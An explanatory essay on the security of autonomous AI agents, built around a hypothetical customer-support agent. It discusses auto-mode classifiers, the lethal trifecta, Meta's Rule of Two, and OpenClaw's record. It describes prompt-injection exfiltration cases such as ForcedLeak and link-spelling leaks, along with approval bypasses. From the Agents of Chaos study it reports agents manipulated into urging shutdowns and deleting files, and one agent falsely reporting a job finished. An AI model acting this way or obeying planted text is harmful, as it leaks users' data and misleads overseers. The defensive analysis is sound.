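Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

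Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder is less convinced, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but that is only four more interruptions per 100 turns. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. No one interrupts an agent left unattended overnight, or answers if it stops to ask a question.

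People also seem to be less involved in harder work. Among requests to use tools that Anthropic's business customers sent through its API, Claude classified 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for complex ones as having some human involvement. It sometimes did so when there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in this data as irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the tool use was in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A support agent emails customers all day, so the 0.8% figure doesn't apply to Version B.

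### Auto mode

*Auto mode* replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two parts. One scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The other is a classifier that decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so planted instructions can't reach it directly and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

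If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. If the software is running without a user interface, it ends the process so that the agent can't keep trying unattended.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It argued that auto mode lets agents work for longer and is safer than the way people actually use permission prompts. Users had started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that run overnight.

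In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the experiment is better evidence.

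In another test, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, measured resistance to prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without additional safeguards. Most of the protection therefore came from the models, so the test provides little evidence about how much auto mode adds.

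The classifier did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends such review for major changes to live systems.

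In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior and that auto mode is better. But he points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts any version could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

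His objection applies especially to unattended agents. If a fault causes Version B to issue the same kind of wrong refund 200 times in a night, the classifier may miss all 200.

Anthropic also uses its data to argue that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in this, since auto mode users at business customers completed about 25% more code changes. But the experiment supports the narrower claim that such a rule could add many clicks and little safety, though it doesn't weaken the case for human approval of a few important actions.

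### Controls that work until morning

Suppose a fault makes Version B pay a wrong $50 refund with every action starting at 10 p.m., and nobody responds until 8 a.m. The table shows the loss by morning with each control used alone.

| Control | Wrong refunds paid by 8 a.m. | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $10,000 |
| Sandbox | 200 | $10,000 |
| Limit of five refunds an hour | 50 | $2,500 |
| Spending limit of $500 a night | 10 | $500 |
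| Refunds wait until noon and staff can cancel them | 0 | $0 |
| Human approval of each refund | 0 | $0 |
| Alert with nobody on call | 200 | $10,000 |
| Automatic stop after 15 refunds in an hour | 15 | $750 |

A sandbox works without a person watching, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. The sandbox also has to be properly isolated. Cline's triage agent had few permissions but shared a cache with a more powerful system, and OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its agents. A company can limit the damage from an escape by keeping valuable credentials out of the sandbox. In a November 2025 post collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

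If the payment service enforces them, rate and spending limits reduce losses even when nobody has noticed a problem. They can also block legitimate work. With a limit of $500 a night, an attacker who triggers $500 of false refunds early in the evening would prevent honest customers from getting refunds until morning. Separate limits for each customer would make that harder.

Making actions reversible helps only if someone checks them in time. If refunds wait for 15 minutes before the bank sends the money, all but the last few will have gone out by 8 a.m. Holding them until noon gives the staff four hours to review them. For deletions, the company can move records to a protected archive and erase them a month later, as long as the agent can't empty the archive itself. The company can also hold emails in a queue.

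Requiring approval for consequential actions also prevents the loss, as long as each request waits until someone answers. If the software approves requests automatically after an hour, all but the last 20 refunds will have gone out by morning. The company should also keep the number of requests small, so that the reviewer finds three unusual ones instead of 200 ordinary ones.

An overnight alert helps before morning only if it wakes someone or triggers an automatic response. If an employee on call stopped the agent within half an hour, the company would lose $500 instead of $10,000. Alerts should use the payment service's records as well as the agent's reports, because the agent's reports can be wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system logs. They also suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's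 permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

An automatic stop is most useful when normal and faulty behavior look clearly different. If Version B usually pays two refunds an hour, 15 in an hour is a clear sign of trouble. An attacker who knew the threshold could take 14 an hour, or 140 by morning, so the company would still need a nightly spending limit. A lower threshold would stop the agent more often when nothing was wrong.

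Stopping the agent also has to cancel its access. After the program closes, its sub-agents may still be running, a scheduled job may restart it, or refunds may be waiting in a queue. A token copied by an attacker will work without the agent, as one did for eight days in Cline's case. The stop mechanism should end all related processes, clear the queue, and revoke every credential that the agent or its sub-agents held. It should then try the old credentials to confirm that the services reject them.

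Credentials that expire automatically provide a backup if the stop mechanism fails. The company could give Version B permission to issue refunds only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when someone is available to respond, and have the payment service enforce those hours. Customers who wrote at night would still get answers to simple questions but would have to wait until morning for refunds.

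## How the features combine

An unattended agent that can only look up delivery dates will do little damage, however badly an attacker misleads it. If it can also open customer records, pay refunds and use third-party tools, the same attack can be expensive. Two well-known rules identify dangerous combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one system all of the following:

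- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, through any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If a company removes any one of these, the theft fails even when the model obeys every planted instruction. In later posts, Willison recommends cutting off external communication, because that usually reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

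Both versions of the support agent have the whole trifecta, since they read strangers' tickets, open customers' accounts and send replies. Salesforce's agent had the same combination, and attackers could have exploited it through ForcedLeak, a flaw that Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security found in 2025. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites that saves each visitor's details as a sales lead, and the researchers typed instructions into one of these forms. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, it collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved sites, but the registration of one approved domain had expired and the researchers had registered it themselves, so the data arrived on their server. Salesforce corrected the list of approved sites and stopped its agent from creating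 links to untrusted ones.

An external channel can seem closed and still carry data. Willison's posts describe several other cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to listed sites, but Anthropic's own service was on the list. Researchers got the agent to upload files there using an attacker's account key, so the attacker could retrieve them.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, it could load outside images and leak data through their addresses.
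- Notion's agent had a web search tool that also accepted full web addresses, so a planted instruction could put private data in an address and have the tool visit it.
- Claude's web-reading tool refused addresses that the model had made up, but it followed links on pages it had already read. A researcher's site offered one link per letter, and the agent spelled out its user's name by choosing links.

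Anthropic closed the last of these by no longer letting the tool follow links from the pages it fetches. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, is broader. It uses conventional software to limit the requests ChatGPT can send out, so a misled model can't override the limits, though planted text can still make an answer wrong. The support agent has no equivalent option because its job is to send replies, but software can restrict who receives them.

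### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), from October of that year, limits an agent to two of these properties within one session:

- **Input:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **Access:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **Action:** it can change state or communicate externally.

("Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file. Meta letters the properties A, B and C, which have nothing to do with Versions A and B of the support agent.)

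Meta requires supervision if a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window. The supervision can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's main example is an agent that manages someone's email. A spam message contains an instruction to forward the inbox's contents to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, by running it without real data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems.

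The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses a ticket that tricks Version B into paying a false refund without revealing anything private. Meta's rule covers this attack because a refund changes state. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the inclusion of state changes and called the rule the best practical advice available while defenses against injection remained unreliable.

But he disagreed with part of Meta's diagram, which originally labeled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that untrusted input and the power to change state can together do harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the access property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without that property could change only things that don't matter, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta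 then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the result depend on what a company counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent reads tickets and pays refunds but can't open customer records. It has two properties and passes if the company counts only private data, but has all three and needs supervision if the company also counts the payment service. The broader definition is the right one. It also makes the access and action properties overlap, since any harmful change must affect a system that matters. In practice, the rule then forbids untrusted text from influencing important actions without supervision.

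Sorting inputs can be just as difficult. A commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, points out that spam and private messages arrive in the same inbox, so an email agent can't easily have one without the other. A support ticket is also a stranger's text that may contain private information, such as a customer's home address. The company can't permanently label the ticket "private" or "untrusted", because sending the address back to that customer is harmless but sending it to anyone else is a leak.

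Meta describes its rule as a supplement to other security measures and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent, for instance, deleted a database without any hostile input. Meta also intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested in August 2026 that this point was near. He wrote that the company should have titled its article on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison was not yet convinced.

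### How a compliant agent can still fail

Version A of the support agent has all three properties but satisfies Meta's rule because a person approves each reply. Version B also has all three but runs without supervision, so it breaks the rule. The company might try to fix Version B by limiting each session or sub-agent to two properties, but the agent's other features can make that arrangement look safer than it is.

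Persistent memory can carry untrusted input from one session into another. Suppose a rule allows an agent no more than two of untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act in any session. On Monday, the agent reads tickets and customer records but can only draft replies, so it complies. It saves a false note about refunds from one ticket. Three weeks later, an employee gives it a list of refunds that the company compiled itself. The agent can now access private data and pay refunds, but it seems to have no untrusted input, so it complies again. Then the software retrieves Monday's note, and a stranger's text reaches an agent that can pay refunds.

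Meta doesn't specify whether "changing state" includes the agent's internal state, a question raised in the commentary on its post. If saving a note counts, Monday's session had all three properties and somebody should have reviewed the note. Alternatively, the company could treat any session that loads a note based on a ticket as having untrusted input. Nearly all of a support agent's notes come from tickets, so most sessions that use memory would then need supervision or lose one of the other properties.

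**Delegation.** Suppose the company rearranges Version B's sub-agents so each has two properties. A reader agent opens tickets and customer records. A refund agent can see orders and pay refunds, but takes requests only from other agents. A web agent looks up courier delays, so it reads pages written by strangers and sends web requests.

Any two agents with different pairs of properties have all three between them. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on which agent sends text to the other:

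| Sender | Recipient | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Refund agent | Instructions in a ticket lead to a false refund |
| Reader | Web agent | Customer records leave in a web request |
| Web agent | Refund agent | Instructions on a web page lead to a false refund |
| Refund agent | Web agent | A malicious page gets the web agent to send out order details |
| Refund agent | Reader | No complete attack unless the reader can send something back |
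| Web agent | Reader | No complete attack unless the reader can send something back |

Four of the six directions are dangerous, even though each agent passes when the company checks it alone. The company therefore has to apply the rule to every group of agents that exchange free text. Sending only fixed fields, such as an order number, removes most of the danger. In ServiceNow's case, the agent that read tickets couldn't update records, but it could recruit another agent that could.

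Suppose the company approves an agent that reads tickets and customer records but can only save drafts for staff. It has untrusted input and access to private data but no external communication, so it passes. The company then connects a remote MCP server for translation. Every request sends text to the server's owner, which is external communication, so the agent now has all three properties. A typical third-party remote server also adds untrusted input, because its owner writes the tool descriptions and results.

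The company would have to repeat its review whenever it added a server or a server changed its tools. Meta suggests that each tool could carry a label listing the properties it involves, so that software could allow a call, block it or request approval. The company should write those labels itself, since it can't trust the ones a server supplies. Willison says vendors can fix leaks in their own products but can't protect users who combine tools from different sources.

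**Unattended operation.** Meta's rule calls for supervision when an agent needs all three properties, but Version B runs unsupervised. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits background processes poorly, because human approval can be disruptive or ineffective there, and says it is researching oversight by other AI agents. A classifier such as Anthropic's auto mode might count as another means of validation, but it missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it is hard to call it "reliable". The company can hold refunds until someone approves them in the morning. Otherwise, an unattended agent should have no more than two of the three properties.

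### Removing one feature at a time

The table shows what changes if the company removes a single feature from Version B and keeps the other four.

| Feature removed | What closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted tickets (only staff write requests) | New attacks through tickets | Malicious servers, false notes from earlier tickets, honest mistakes |
| Persistent memory | False notes that affect later sessions | Leaks and false refunds within a session, malicious servers, honest mistakes |
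| Delegation (one agent does all the work) | Forged reports and self-copying prompts among the sub-agents | Leaks, false refunds, false notes, malicious servers, honest mistakes |
| Third-party MCP tools | Malicious tool descriptions, theft by a server's owner | Leaks, false refunds and false notes through tickets, honest mistakes |
| Unattended operation (a person approves each reply and refund) | Nothing completely, but the reviewer can stop errors that are visible in a reply or refund | False notes, data sent to a server before approval, anything the reviewer misses |

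Removing any one feature still leaves at least one attack path open. Excluding strangers' tickets would stop the most attacks, but the company would no longer have a customer support agent. Removing delegation could increase the risk, because the agent that reads tickets would then hold every permission. The refund attack remains possible unless the company also removes the power to pay refunds.

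Restoring approval for refunds is probably the best single change. It protects against attacks and mistakes, and a reviewer could keep up with an agent that normally pays two refunds an hour.

The company can also keep a feature but limit what it can do. For example, if the company takes accounts and recipients from the customer's login, it protects other customers' records from a malicious ticket, whichever of the five features are present. A malicious server could still steal the data the agent sends it, unless the company doesn't connect third-party servers to the agent that opens records.

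### Whether the effects add or multiply

AIVSS adds its ratings for an agent's features, but actual losses may not add up this way. For example, suppose two injections succeed each year, and each causes one wrong $50 refund in every session it reaches. An injection reaches only one session unless the agent has memory, where it can leave a false note that carries it into ten. A reviewer, if there is one, catches half of the wrong refunds and deletes the false note after catching the first.

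| Expected loss per year | With a reviewer | Without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | $50 | $100 |
| With memory | about $100 | $1,000 |

With a reviewer and no memory, the loss is $50. Adding memory raises it to $100, because about one wrong refund per injection gets through before the reviewer finds the false note. Removing the reviewer instead also raises it to $100. If the two effects added, making both changes would bring the loss to $150, and if they multiplied, it would be $200. The actual loss is $1,000, because the false note lasts longer without a reviewer to find it.

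These numbers are invented, but the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues suggests a similar dependence between features. Delegating to a second agent blocked the attack only when that agent's tool was narrow. Neither a fixed number of points for delegation nor a fixed multiplier can describe that result. The evidence is thin, because the test was small and the reported results show only whether each attack worked.

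*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for classifying agent platforms, calls tool access "the amplifier" of prompt injection and says that systems without external tools show few successful attacks. This fits multiplying the risks of untrusted input and tool access better than adding them, since untrusted input does little harm when the agent has no power to act. But the claim summarizes other assessments, and the paper gives no attack success rates with and without tools.

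A thorough test of the five features would run the same attacks against 32 (2⁵) versions of one agent, covering every combination. Testing only how memory and human review interact takes four versions, one for each cell in the table above.

### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that connects a language model to messaging apps and to the user's computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. By late April 2026, it had over 360,000 stars on GitHub. It has most of the five features:

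- It reads web pages, emails and chat messages that strangers can write.
- It keeps its personality and accumulated knowledge in files that it loads at every start.
- It can install third-party "skills" from a public marketplace, ClawHub, and use MCP servers.
- It can run on a schedule, and many users let it act without approving each step.

Li and colleagues classify OpenClaw as a single agent, although several OpenClaw agents can share a chat channel. It usually runs with all the permissions of the user's main computer account. A planted instruction could therefore make it read private files, send them out, and save the instruction in its memory files, where it would survive a restart.

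By April 2026, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. Kraishan found no hidden instructions in the MCP registry, but that result isn't directly comparable, because many of the malicious skills used fake error messages to trick people into installing ordinary malware, which his search wouldn't have counted.

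OpenClaw's human approval was also weak. Li and colleagues describe four flaws that let an attacker bypass it. In one, choosing "allow always" approved only the outer part of a command, so an attacker could replace the inner part and run it without another prompt. They also cite a Microsoft assessment that most users choose "allow always" for convenience. An agent that relied on human approval to satisfy the Rule of Two would therefore often have had no supervision in practice.

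Other flaws had little to do with language models. One let a malicious web page take control of an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's computer by connecting to it directly, without prompt injection. In late March, monitoring found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, although the software was meant for local use. More than 15,000 of them had known flaws that would let an outsider run commands.

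This record shows that each weakness existed, but not how much any one feature contributed. Li and colleagues compiled it partly from security vendors' counts, which differ in what they include. OpenClaw's popularity also attracted researchers, so a less popular agent with the same flaws would have had fewer advisories. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the severity of OpenClaw's risks depends on whether several people share the agent, whether outsiders can message it, whether it uses third-party skills, and whether it can reach sensitive accounts.

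*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw succeeded, or about 55%. The success rate was 85.7% for attempts to obtain login credentials and 80% for attempts to send data out. The overall rate depends heavily on how many easy attacks the test included. For example, all 14 reconnaissance attempts succeeded, and these included tasks such as listing the computer's users.

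### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* tested OpenClaw agents in a setting closer to everyday use. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases in detail.

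One case combined untrusted input, memory and communication between agents:

1. A researcher who wasn't the owner of an agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server.
2. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The document itself was on a website where the researcher could still edit it.
3. The researcher added "holidays" on which agents had to follow special rules.
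4. When someone reminded Ash to check the constitution, it tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members.
5. Ash shared the link with another agent, although nobody had asked it to.

Anyone reviewing Ash's memory would have found a link to a document that was harmless when Ash saved it. Deleting suspicious notes wouldn't have helped unless the reviewer had opened the link after the document changed. The owner could have stored a copy of the approved text, or a hash of it, as a company does when it pins a tool description.

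In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the original channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, which started a new session where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. There it accepted the false identity and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files. Meta's rule relies on a fresh context window to remove hostile text, but starting fresh can also remove the agent's reasons for suspicion. For the support agent, the company should keep warnings about an account in a database that ordinary software checks in every session.

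Communication between agents also wasted resources. A researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, a small amount of computing, but neither agent stopped it. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done. An orchestrator that relied on such a report would treat the job as finished while the programs kept running.

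The study wasn't designed to measure how often agents fail. It had no comparison group without memory or without other agents, so it can't show how much each feature added to the risk. It also provides little evidence about unattended operation, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

Some attacks failed, and in one case one agent helped another. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that it looked like manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful. In another test, a researcher emailed both agents claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. The agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking that same account. If the account really had been stolen, the thief could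 have given the same answer, and the agents' agreement would only have made them more confident in it.
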